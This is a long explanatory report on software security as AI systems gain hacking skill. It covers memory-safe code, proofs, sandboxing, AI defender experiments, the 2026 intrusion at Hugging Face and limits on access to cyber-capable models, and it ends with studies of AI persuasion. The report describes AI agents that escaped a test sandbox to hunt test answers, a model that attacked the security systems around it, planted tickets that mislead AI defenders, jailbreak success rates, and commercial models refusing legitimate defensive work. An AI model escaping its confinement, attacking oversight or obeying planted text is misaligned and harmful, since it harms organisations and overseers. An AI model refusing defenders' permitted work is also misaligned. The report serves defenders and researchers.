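In C and C++, programmers have to make sure that every read and write stays inside the memory set aside for it. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Python enforce this automatically. If a Rust program tries to access the eleventh item in a list of ten, it stops, while a C program may read or overwrite whatever lies next in memory. The Rust program has still crashed, but a crash is usually less harmful than an attacker running their own code.

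The best-known measurements come from Google, which began writing much of Android's new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 24% in 2024 and under 20% in 2025. The yearly number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share didn't fall just because other flaws became more common. In November 2025, Google estimated that its Rust code had about 0.2 memory flaws per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 for its C and C++ code. That gap is probably too large to be explained by people having had less time to search the newer Rust code.

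For new code, switching from C++ to Rust may even save money once programmers have learned Rust. Google reported that its Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes and that it had to withdraw them about a quarter as often.

Rewriting old code is the most expensive part, and Google mostly left its old code unchanged. Its engineers argued that flaws in old code become rarer as people find and fix them, so most of the danger comes from new code. AI searches weaken that argument because they found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and the 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which had survived long after most of the easy ones were gone.

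AI translation has made some rewriting much faster. In February 2026, the developers of Ladybird, a web browser still in development, announced that they had used AI coding tools to move part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. The work took two weeks and produced about 25,000 lines of code. Andreas Kling, who leads the project, estimated that it would have taken him several months by hand. He directed the work closely and required the new version to produce exactly the same output as the old one. He could check this with tens of thousands of existing tests, a more thorough set than most old programs have.

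A translation that produces identical output also keeps the original program's mistakes of logic. If somebody translated the dental booking program this way, the upload page would still accept a stranger's program. Most of the flaws that every model found in HoF-Bench were in JavaScript or PHP, both memory-safe languages. A memory-safe program also depends on underlying code that may not be memory-safe. Java4Shell, for example, was a flaw in the platform that runs Java programs.

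### Proofs and what they leave out

Formal verification means proving mathematically that code meets a specification, an exact statement of what the code should do. A computer checks the proof. The proof covers every input the specification allows for, unlike a search for flaws that finds none.

The standard example is seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls access to a computer's memory and hardware). Its developers completed the main proof in 2009. Proving the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C took about 20 person-years, including work on methods and tools that later projects could reuse. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. Developers have therefore mostly reserved full proofs for small, critical components such as kernels and encryption code.

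A proof shows only that software meets its specification, which may itself be wrong or incomplete. If the specification for the dental upload page requires it to accept every file that passes the picture check and reject all others, the original page meets it, because the mistake is in the check itself. Researchers had proved important security properties of the procedure by which a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network, but in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef showed that attackers could make devices reuse an encryption key and expose their traffic. The proofs were still correct, but they hadn't covered the moment when a device starts using its key.

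AI systems have become useful for writing proofs. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for code and a proof that the code met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for such proofs, but only 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. Most of the tasks were far smaller than a real program. In February 2026, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, described a larger example. A colleague had used Claude to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean and prove that unpacking a compressed file always returns the original.

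Two months later, Kiran Gopinathan tested that library by fuzzing and found no memory errors in the verified code. He did find one in the Lean software that runs it, and a way to crash an unverified part of the library. The experiment supports the value of the proof, which protects only the code it covers.

AI has therefore made it easier to prove a program correct, but has helped less with deciding what "correct" means. The specification for a compression program fits in a sentence. A booking system's specification would have to cover who may see which patient's records, when a locum's access ends and what happens to a card photograph after payment. A model could draft it, but somebody at the practice would have to catch any mistakes.

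### Confining an intruder

Defenders who use confinement assume that some flaw will let an attacker in, so they limit what the attacker can reach. A sandbox restricts a program's access to the rest of the computer. Network zones limit which machines can connect to each other. Least privilege gives each person and program only the access their job requires. If the server that receives insurance cards can't open the patient database, it doesn't much matter which flaw an attacker used to take control of the server.

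These measures don't change the program, so they can be used on far more existing software than can be rewritten or proved correct. They can even protect equipment that will never get a patch. The French shop owners who disconnected their refrigeration controllers were using a crude form of confinement.

Running a sandbox uses extra computing resources. When Chrome began separating websites into different processes in 2018, Google measured about 10–13% more memory use. For an office, labour usually costs more. Someone has to work out which machines need to communicate, write the rules, and update them when the office buys a new scanner. If a rule stops the receptionist from printing, the quickest fix is an exception that lets everything through, and such exceptions tend to stay in place.

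Confinement fails if the barrier itself has a flaw or leaves a permitted route to something valuable. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), the security engineer Horatau criticises the test environment from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July. The agents were isolated, but all could reach one shared component that had network access. Horatau calls this a classic failure of separation and points out that designers of modern sandboxes, such as those in browsers, assume the sandbox will eventually fail, so they add other protections behind it.

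AISI's Zero Energy test gives some idea of how much confinement achieves by itself. The simulated company's barriers didn't stop GPT-6.2 Astra, but a typical run took 15.4 hours, which helps defenders only if they use that time to find the intruder.

### Noticing him and recovering

Monitoring can detect intruders by what they do after getting in, whichever flaw they used. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for automated defence, uses fixed rules for clear cases. For example, when an account logs on to machines in a pattern typical of an intruder moving through a network, the system ends the session or disconnects the machine. It passes more ambiguous signs, such as a burst of failed logins across several machines, to a language model that can analyse them together.

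Monitoring software can watch old and new programs alike, but it produces false alarms. If an organisation records 100,000 events a day and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, that makes 100 false alarms a day, and staff may miss a real attack among them. Automatically disconnecting flagged machines saves time, but a mistake could cut off a hospital ward's computers mid-shift.

Language models can sort alerts much faster than people, but attackers can influence what the models read. In an example from *StateFence* (2026), a finance computer shows signs of an intrusion, but an attacker has planted a support ticket with a request that the AI defender treat the event as harmless. An intruder who can write to the logs or tickets may therefore be able to get the AI to dismiss signs of the attack.

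After detecting an intruder, the defender has to evict him by ending his sessions, replacing every password and key he may have copied, and rebuilding the machines he controlled. A thorough eviction may also require shutting down the service, as GitBook did for 16 hours.

Backups are among the cheapest protections and work for almost any software. They need to be offline, or at least out of reach of any account an intruder could take over, because attackers look for them. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, 94% of organisations hit by ransomware said the attackers had tried to damage their backups, and 57% of those attempts succeeded. An organisation that restores from a backup loses whatever it recorded after the last good copy, and a copy made during the intrusion may contain the intruder's software.

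### When AI systems attack and defend

Several experiments have tested whether AI agents can do this defensive work while another AI agent attacks. Much of the evidence comes from Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that makes the agents it tests and benefits if organisations decide they need AI defenders.

In the company's earlier study, *Cybersecurity AI*, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other team's. Each team used one attacking and one defending agent, both running Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. The 23 matches produced 46 team results. The defending agent fixed at least one flaw in 25 (54.3%), and the attacking agent got into the opposing machine in 13 (28.3%). A difference that large is unlikely to arise by chance.

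These percentages are shares of team results, so a defender that fixed one flaw and left five others still counts as a success. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a later paper from the company, wrongly presents the 54.3% as a share of vulnerabilities patched.

The defenders' advantage disappeared under stricter standards. Only 11 teams (23.9%) fixed a flaw and kept their services fully available, and 7 (15.2%) also kept the opponent out. Neither result differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%. Some defenders damaged their own services by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents.

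With only 46 results, though, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two sides are equal. The attackers' success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 percentage points below to 30 points above the rate at which defenders met the strictest standard. That standard is also slightly odd, because it counts a team that fixed nothing as failing even if its opponent never got in. Attackers failed to enter 33 of the 46 machines, but only 7 defences counted as "complete".

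In April 2026, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues) reported a larger experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 attacked simulated networks with and without AI defenders. The defenders started with administrator access and knew which machines to protect, while the attacker had to find its own way around. The paper's headline result is that defenders reduced attackers' success to between 0 and 55%.

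| Simulated network and defence | Attacker's result without a defender | Attacker's result with a defender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, defender on one | 6 of 6 targets | 4 of 6 |
| 6 machines, all defended | 6 of 6 targets | 0 |
| 30 machines, defender on one | 20 of 30 targets | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| 30 machines, all defended | 20 of 30 targets | 0 |
| Company network, Opus 4.6 defending | 11 of 13 machines | 6 of 13 |
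| Company network, smaller model defending | 11 of 13 machines | 11 of 13 |
| Two linked organisations, either model defending | 16 machines | 0 |

The range of 0 to 55% leaves out the worst defences. A single defender on one machine in the larger network made almost no difference, because the attacker used one of the other machines with the same flaw. The 55% comes from the company network, where the attacker took over six machines instead of eleven. It still gained control of the accounts for the whole network, but took about 12 hours instead of 4.

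The defenders kept the attacker out of the 30-machine network completely, but only by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable. This would have counted as a failure under the availability standard in the company's earlier contests.

The two linked organisations look like the most impressive case partly because the undefended attack ran for much longer. With Opus 4.6 defending, the monitoring system detected the attacker within 32 minutes, and the defender contained it 16 minutes later without losing a machine. The undefended attacker took 16 machines, but over about 48 hours and several sessions. The defended tests ended after roughly 7 hours with Opus 4.6 and 5 hours with the smaller model, once the attacker had stopped making progress. In its first undefended session, which lasted about 4 hours, the attacker took only three machines, so three to zero is a fairer comparison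 than sixteen to zero.

The smaller model also contributed little to its result there. It put its blocking rules on its own machine instead of the organisations' firewalls and watched the wrong part of the network. Most of the protection came from strong passwords and limits on repeated logins, which were in place before the test. On the company network, where passwords were weak, the same model detected the attacker in about 20 minutes but failed to change the passwords, and later locked itself out permanently. Each of these defended results comes from a single run, so small differences between them are weak evidence.

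An AI defender with a narrower job acted quickly. In *PocketAgents* (2026), agents investigated alerts in a small simulated company and could block network connections. In 13 of 18 trials, the agent confined the attack to the first machine and no files got out. In those trials, the first block came 26 to 76 seconds after the investigation began. Three of the other five trials never reached the agent because the model's provider rejected the request.

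Alias Robotics reports even better results for its own security product. According to Mayoral-Vilches, the product reduced the share of objectives an AI attacker achieved from 79% to 14% on a humanoid robot and from 75% to 8% on a robot lawn mower. The product combines an AI defender with ordinary firewalls and stricter settings, so these figures don't show how much the AI contributed. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that an AI defender can itself be attacked.

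A defender trained against one kind of attacker may also do worse against another. In simulations described in *The MAL Simulator* (2026), trained defenders did significantly worse against an attacker that had itself learned by trial and error than against the scripted attackers. The learned attacker tended to take a route with fewer visible steps, which gave the defenders less to detect. Tests against a fixed attacker may therefore make a defence look better than it will be once attackers adapt.

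### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested these protections in practice. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the company's own AI systems with the discovery. A language model sorted the security alerts, and a pattern across several of them revealed the intrusion. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that the company detected and contained the breach before OpenAI contacted it.

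Hugging Face still discovered the intrusion late. The agents were active from 9 July until 13 July, when the security team cut their network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises the company's fuller report of 27 July. Several monitoring tools issued warnings during the attack, but the system did not raise their priority enough, and nobody put them together in time.

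AI attackers continue to operate at weekends. About two-thirds of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions took place on Saturday 11 and Sunday 12 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Its earlier arrangements presumably did not ensure this.

To evict the agents, the company closed the flaws they had used, rebuilt the affected machines, and replaced the stolen passwords and keys. It also began replacing others as a precaution. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had collected, because the agents had disguised their traffic. Replacing only that quarter would have left many stolen keys working.

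Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task it says would normally have taken days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused to help because the material contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen keys from leaving its systems. It now advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one.

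The damage was small for an intrusion this deep. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with cybersecurity tests. They also read some search records. The public models and published software were undamaged.

That was not entirely due to Hugging Face's defences. The agents were looking for the answers to a test. According to noze, they had gained permission to change some of the company's source code, but a later review found no unauthorised changes. A criminal with the same access might have planted malicious code for Hugging Face's many users to download, and four days would have been plenty of time to do it.

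### Which layers fail together

The Hugging Face break-in became serious in large part because of one shared account. A configuration mistake had given the account administrator rights over several internal groups of servers that were meant to be separate. Anyone with its key could get into all of them, even if the barriers between them were working perfectly.

Monitoring can become a shared weakness too. In the company network that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested, the Opus 4.6 defender's best countermeasure was changing the administrators' passwords, but it left the monitoring system on its factory password. That system had recorded the defender's commands, including the new passwords, and the attacker read them there.

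An identity system, which manages logins for a whole organisation, creates the same problem on a larger scale, because an attacker who controls it may get past every layer that depends on those logins. Security products often have similarly broad powers so that they can inspect and isolate machines. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 showed how many computers can fail together, even without an attacker, when they all run the same protective software.

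AI defenders could add another common cause of failure. If the model that sorts alerts also decides which machines to isolate, one planted message may mislead it at both tasks. If all the defensive agents depend on one provider, a refusal or an outage may stop them all during an attack.

Memory-safe code and proofs generally fail for different reasons. A stolen administrator password doesn't put a memory error into a Rust program, but neither protection helps much against someone who logs in with that password. In the attack on the undefended simulated company network, the attacker exploited no software flaws. It used default and reused passwords and ordinary administrative tools.

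The dental group's technician can look for such overlaps by listing, for each protection, every account and product that could switch it off. If one account or product could switch off the network zones, the monitoring and the backups, it would help to have a separate administrator account for the backups. It would also help to keep a backup on a drive that she unplugs and takes home, because an attacker with stolen passwords can't erase a disconnected drive.

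## Limiting who can use the most capable models

Defenders can't choose which AI model an attacker uses, but the companies that build the models have some control over it. If they keep the most capable models away from attackers, defenders who do have access can find and repair flaws first. This advantage lasts only until attackers get a comparable model elsewhere, so restricting access mainly delays them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls this interval "preparation time".

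### Partners, verified users and the public

Anthropic strictly restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, keeping it from the public and sharing it with its Project Glasswing partners. It didn't expect this restriction to hold for long. In its 7 April announcement, Anthropic warned that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

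OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which began in mid-2026, sorts defenders into tiers. Most start in the Blue tier, which covers work such as finding flaws, reviewing code and analysing malicious software, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. The Red tier offers advanced or unreleased models to customers who test defences by attacking them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reports that OpenAI introduced both tiers in August, along with partnerships with 16 security vendors.

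OpenAI verifies defenders before it gives them this access. An identity check can make a ban last, because a banned attacker could otherwise open another account. However, it can't reveal what somebody intends to do.

OpenAI gives everyone else a version trained to refuse advanced cyber requests, and adds classifiers, which are separate programs that look for signs of misuse. It also investigates abuse and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

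### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity under its own policy for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

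Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. It might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. In expert-led tests, it escaped a browser's sandbox and, separately, gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account. These are OpenAI's own results, though Astra's later success in AISI's Zero Energy network makes them easier to believe.

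Astra was labelled Critical, but OpenAI began releasing it broadly two days later, as the company's *Safety overview* (2026) announced, and restricted only advanced cyber work. At first, only a small group of testers could do such work, with Daybreak Blue to follow. This restriction is weaker than the one on Mythos Preview in April, because any Astra user can try to get past the model's refusals, whereas outsiders couldn't send Mythos Preview a request at all.

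The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that OpenAI gave a limited number of Red customers access to GPT-6 Cyber in November. OpenAI says the model beats Astra at most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. These customers must meet extra identity and account security requirements, and the model checks in with OpenAI more often during high-risk work.

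### Four to seven months

Open-weight models are the main limit on how long such restrictions help, because a developer can't take back a model that people have downloaded. In July, AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, released in February. On simulated networks it matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, but AISI had fewer of those tests and treated them as weaker evidence.

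Both of those Claude models came before Mythos Preview, and AISI cautioned that the lag couldn't be used to predict how soon open-weight models would match that model's large improvement. Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, did not match it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, though it did finish the whole attack in one of ten runs.

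Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closer. On 14 August the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Anthropic's later comparison on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). Chance could easily explain a difference that small. By this measure, the head start that began on 7 April had ended by the end of August, less than five months later.

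One test is weak evidence, though, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 further behind on Epoch AI's broader cyber index. Help Net Security reports that in early December the UK's National Cyber Security Centre estimated the lag at 4 to 6 months, based on AISI's work, and expected open-weight models with Astra's hacking skill during 2027. Such models would arrive between January and April if we count AISI's range of 4 to 7 months from Astra's release.

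The gap could be shorter for the newest models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculates that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. But he measured general ability, and Kimi K3 shows that a strong general model can be much weaker at building exploits.

Few people own the hardware to run the largest open-weight models, but this isn't much of an obstacle to attackers, who can pay a hosting company to run a model for them. Kimi K3, for example, needs at least eight top-end AI processors, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware).

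An attacker who can defeat a closed model's safeguards doesn't need to wait for an open-weight model. By August, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones in AISI's tests. The 4 to 7 months therefore depend on those safeguards holding.

### What defenders can repair in that time

Tuskira estimated that three to five months pass between a private report of a flaw and an installed fix at a large organisation. If repairs take five months and defenders have a four-month head start, even a flaw reported on the first day stays open for a month after attackers catch up. If repairs take three months and the head start is seven, flaws reported in the first four months can be fixed before attackers catch up.

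The share of users protected against a typical reported flaw is roughly

protected share = share of flaws patched × share of users who install the patch

Anthropic's experience gives a rough value for the first factor. By 2 November, maintainers had patched at most 39% of the findings it had reported by 22 May, 5.4 months earlier. For October's PHP flaws, the second factor was 96% on networks where the hosting company installs updates and, after two weeks, 23% on cloud servers that owners update themselves. Multiplying the two factors gives about 37% of users protected on the managed networks and 9% on the cloud servers.

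The figures come from different software, so the result is only a rough guide. Owners keep installing patches after the first two weeks, so 9% is too low for older patches. But the calculation leaves out flaws that Anthropic had found but not reported, and flaws that nobody had found. Attackers use only a small share of flaws, so repairing the most dangerous ones first could prevent much more harm than these percentages suggest.

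Users of software that updates itself are better protected, but the patches create a new risk once attackers have a capable model. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Anyone who opened the attacker's web page in the current version of Firefox could have had files stolen without clicking on anything.

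Each attack took less than 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing, after the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and testing. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. Similar attempts on Chrome failed. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship them, because even weekly updates may be too slow.

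Some of Daybreak's newer tools are meant to speed up repair. Defense Factory, which OpenAI introduced in November, traces a reported flaw through the code and prepares a fix, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026). Engineers still have to review and test each fix, so the tool helps least where nobody has time to do that.

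Lambert doubts that the head start mattered as much as its supporters claim. He argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, because little had visibly changed a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. By 30 October, after the PHP flaws and several other serious disclosures, he still largely believed this, but was nervous about it. But attackers who downloaded GLM-5.3 faced software that defenders had been repairing with Mythos Preview since April, including Firefox, in which Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws. We would expect a quiet September if the head start had worked, so the quiet can't show that the head start was unnecessary.

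### Refusals that stop defenders

Defenders work with the same exploits and malicious programs as attackers, so a model that refuses attackers' requests often refuses defenders' requests too. Even an accurate filter can block more requests from defenders than from attackers, because defenders send far more of them. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 security requests come from attackers, and the filter blocks 90% of those and 2% of the rest. It would block 90 requests from attackers and 198 from defenders.

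Hugging Face says its investigators turned to GLM-5.2 in July because commercial models refused their requests. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's safeguards sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive work, and that it launched the model with more friction than it ultimately wants.

Defenders can plan around a model's open refusal, but hidden limits make it worse at security work without any explanation to the user. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini complain more about the hidden limits. They work for Hacktron, which sells AI security testing, and are considering open-weight models partly to avoid depending on providers that can impose such limits.

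Developers use verified access to let defenders use their most capable models. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. But The Vanguard USA reports that some researchers say the Blue tier's limits still put them at a disadvantage against attackers using open-weight models without safeguards. This objection will become stronger as open-weight models improve, because closed models' refusals will then hinder fewer attackers but just as many defenders. Verification also takes time, so an organisation should apply before an intruder gets into its network.

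### Small firms and poorer countries

When a developer limits its most capable models to chosen partners, those partners gain an advantage over everyone left out. In November, OpenAI announced that it was supplying its cyber models to NATO, which had used up to 300 billion tokens a month. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* also names the EU's cybersecurity agency, the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry. European governments already have more security staff than most poorer countries do, although an announcement about NATO's allies would naturally feature Europe.

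To widen access, OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised models, training and technical support for defenders of essential services around the world. Mboizi reports in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* (2026) that OpenAI wants defenders to use the support within six months and gives priority to those with few resources. A water company with no programmers, for example, may need the training more than the model.

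Small firms can also benefit from the most capable models without having access to them. Poland's response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik's network routers. The fixes are as useful to a shop in Nairobi as to a ministry in Warsaw, if the shop installs them. ITPro reports that more than 30 open-source projects, including curl and Python, had joined OpenAI's repair initiative by June. This works for flaws in shared software, but OpenAI and NATO won't fix the weak password on the dental group's own server.

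### Copies, thefts and safeguards that fail

A competitor can copy some of a closed model's skill through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 may have been illegally distilled from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. They haven't proved it, and Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, didn't respond to Axios. If distillation is common, refusals may slow the spread of hacking skill a little, because a copier can't learn from exploits that a model won't write. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 lagged so far behind at building exploits.

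Someone who stole a model's weights could get around limits on who can use it, since they would have the whole model and could strip out its refusals. With access to its weights, Anthropic weakened the refusals in GLM-5.3, and the model could still do most of its normal tasks.

In May 2026, Anthropic said that no company had strong enough safeguards to release models like Mythos Preview to the public. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, which by Raschka's measure was the most capable public model at the time. Pedhapati and colleagues say that Fable blocks security work outright. The release need not contradict the May statement, because a model that refuses nearly all security work doesn't have to distinguish attackers from defenders.

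OpenAI was more confident in September, when it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. In its tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would still have a 59% chance of getting Astra to comply at least once, compared with over 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacker would then have to get past the classifiers, probably many times, since an attack takes many requests. Each failed attempt also gives OpenAI a chance to close the attacker's account.

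Safeguards can't help when the developer turns them off, as OpenAI did for the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public models at the time would have prevented the intrusion. It has since tested whether its models attack the surrounding security systems when their assigned task is too hard. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, but OpenAI designed these simulations after the intrusion, and they may not show how Astra would behave in other situations.

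## AI against human persuaders in debate and dialogue

The limits on Astra and GPT-6 Cyber are meant to keep hackers from using them, but anyone can already subscribe to a model that argues well. Researchers have been testing AI systems against human persuaders for years, and the AI didn't always win.

### From a lost debate to a quiz

In 2019, IBM's Project Debater, a system built for formal debates, debated the former European debating champion Harish Natarajan before an audience in San Francisco. The system argued for subsidising preschools and lost, as support for subsidies fell from 79% to 62% and opposition rose from 13% to 30%. Most of the audience had agreed with the system at the start, so it had more people to lose than to gain. But when people scored transcripts without knowing who had written them, only expert debaters did better than the system on opening statements, according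 to Nature Asia. Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too* quotes Noam Slonim of IBM, who tested the system on 80 topics and called it "somewhat inferior on average" to expert debaters.

General-purpose language models did better a few years later. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports on 600 short online debates among 900 people, who faced either each other or GPT-4. Each person argued a randomly assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and marked their own opinion on a five-point scale before and after. In half of the debates, the opponent received personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation.

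With those details, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties. This figure follows from the study's main estimate, that the odds of agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) ≈ 64.4%

Without the personal details, GPT-4 had no statistically significant lead. The original article concluded that the details had made GPT-4 more persuasive, but in September 2026 *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error in that comparison. With the error fixed, a difference this large would arise about 7% of the time even if the details had no effect, which is above the usual 5% threshold. GPT-4's lead over human opponents when it had the details still stands, but we can't tell how much of that lead came from them.

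*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who had money at stake. Participants earned a reward for answering quiz questions correctly, while a persuader pushed them towards a particular answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They gave the answer the persuader was pushing 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human.

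People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answers and fell to 55.1% when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders moved accuracy less in both directions, to 78.0% and 62.4%.

Claude's lead also shrank by roughly a point with each question, from about 13 points on the first to about 4 by the tenth. Participants who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one later followed its advice 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. They didn't become warier of human persuaders in the same way. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, the AI had a significant lead only when it argued for wrong answers, and the researchers had to compare it with the human persuaders from the first experiment.

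### Champions, canvassers and everyone else

None of these human opponents after Natarajan was a professional or highly trained persuader. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) sought such people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments, supported by AISI, ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The revised version of the paper, dated 9 November 2026, adds a follow-up survey.

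In the first three experiments, participants recruited online rated their agreement with a position on a UK policy issue by answering three questions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and answered the questions again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a human or AI persuader and didn't tell them which it was. They measured the persuasive effects relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

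The AI persuaders were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. They were instructed to persuade by giving information. This strategy had worked best in three earlier experiments, with a total of 76,977 participants and 19 models, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025).

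The human persuaders competed for bonuses of up to £1,000, so they had good reason to try hard. Some were ordinary people, and others had qualified through a four-round online persuasion tournament. The 56 elite debaters had competed in world championships. They chose their issues, researched them in advance and practised on real participants for about an hour and a half. The 19 professional canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held around 10,000 such conversations. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week ahead.

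The AI systems beat every group.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead in points | Humans' own effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 8.2 | about 4.6 |
| Tournament winners | 5.6 | about 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 | about 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 | 6.9 |

All four leads come from one statistical model, which estimates a single effect for the AI systems. That effect is about 12.8 points, the sum of the canvassers' effect and the AI systems' lead over them. Subtracting the other leads from 12.8 gives the approximate figures in the last column. By these estimates, debaters were 3.6 points more persuasive than ordinary people, and the AI systems were 4.6 points more persuasive than the debaters.

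The same paper elsewhere gives AI's lead over the debaters as 6.0 points. The debaters took part in the first experiment. The 4.6-point figure compares their result with the average AI result across the first three experiments, while the 6.0-point figure uses only the AI systems in the first, which did better than that average. The 6.0-point figure is the fairer measure of how the debaters did against the AI in their own experiment, since both sides drew on the same pool of participants at the same time. The 4.6-point figure is the more conservative estimate and can be compared directly with the other rows of the table.

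Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect, because a group average can hide a few exceptional individuals. No human persuader did better than the AI. People within a group differed little, with a typical spread of about 0.7 points around the group's average. The skills that win debates in front of trained judges seem to make only a small difference in a text chat with a stranger.

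### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

Before the first experiment, the debaters had practised without learning how persuasive they had been. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 elite debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their own record and see what the AI would have written at important moments in their conversations.

AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1 after coaching, a drop of nearly a third. Starting from the 4.6 in the table would understate the drop, because only the 6.0 and the 4.1 each come from a comparison within one experiment. We can't credit the whole drop to the coaching tool, because the coached and uncoached results come from different experiments, and the coached debaters had more practice by then.

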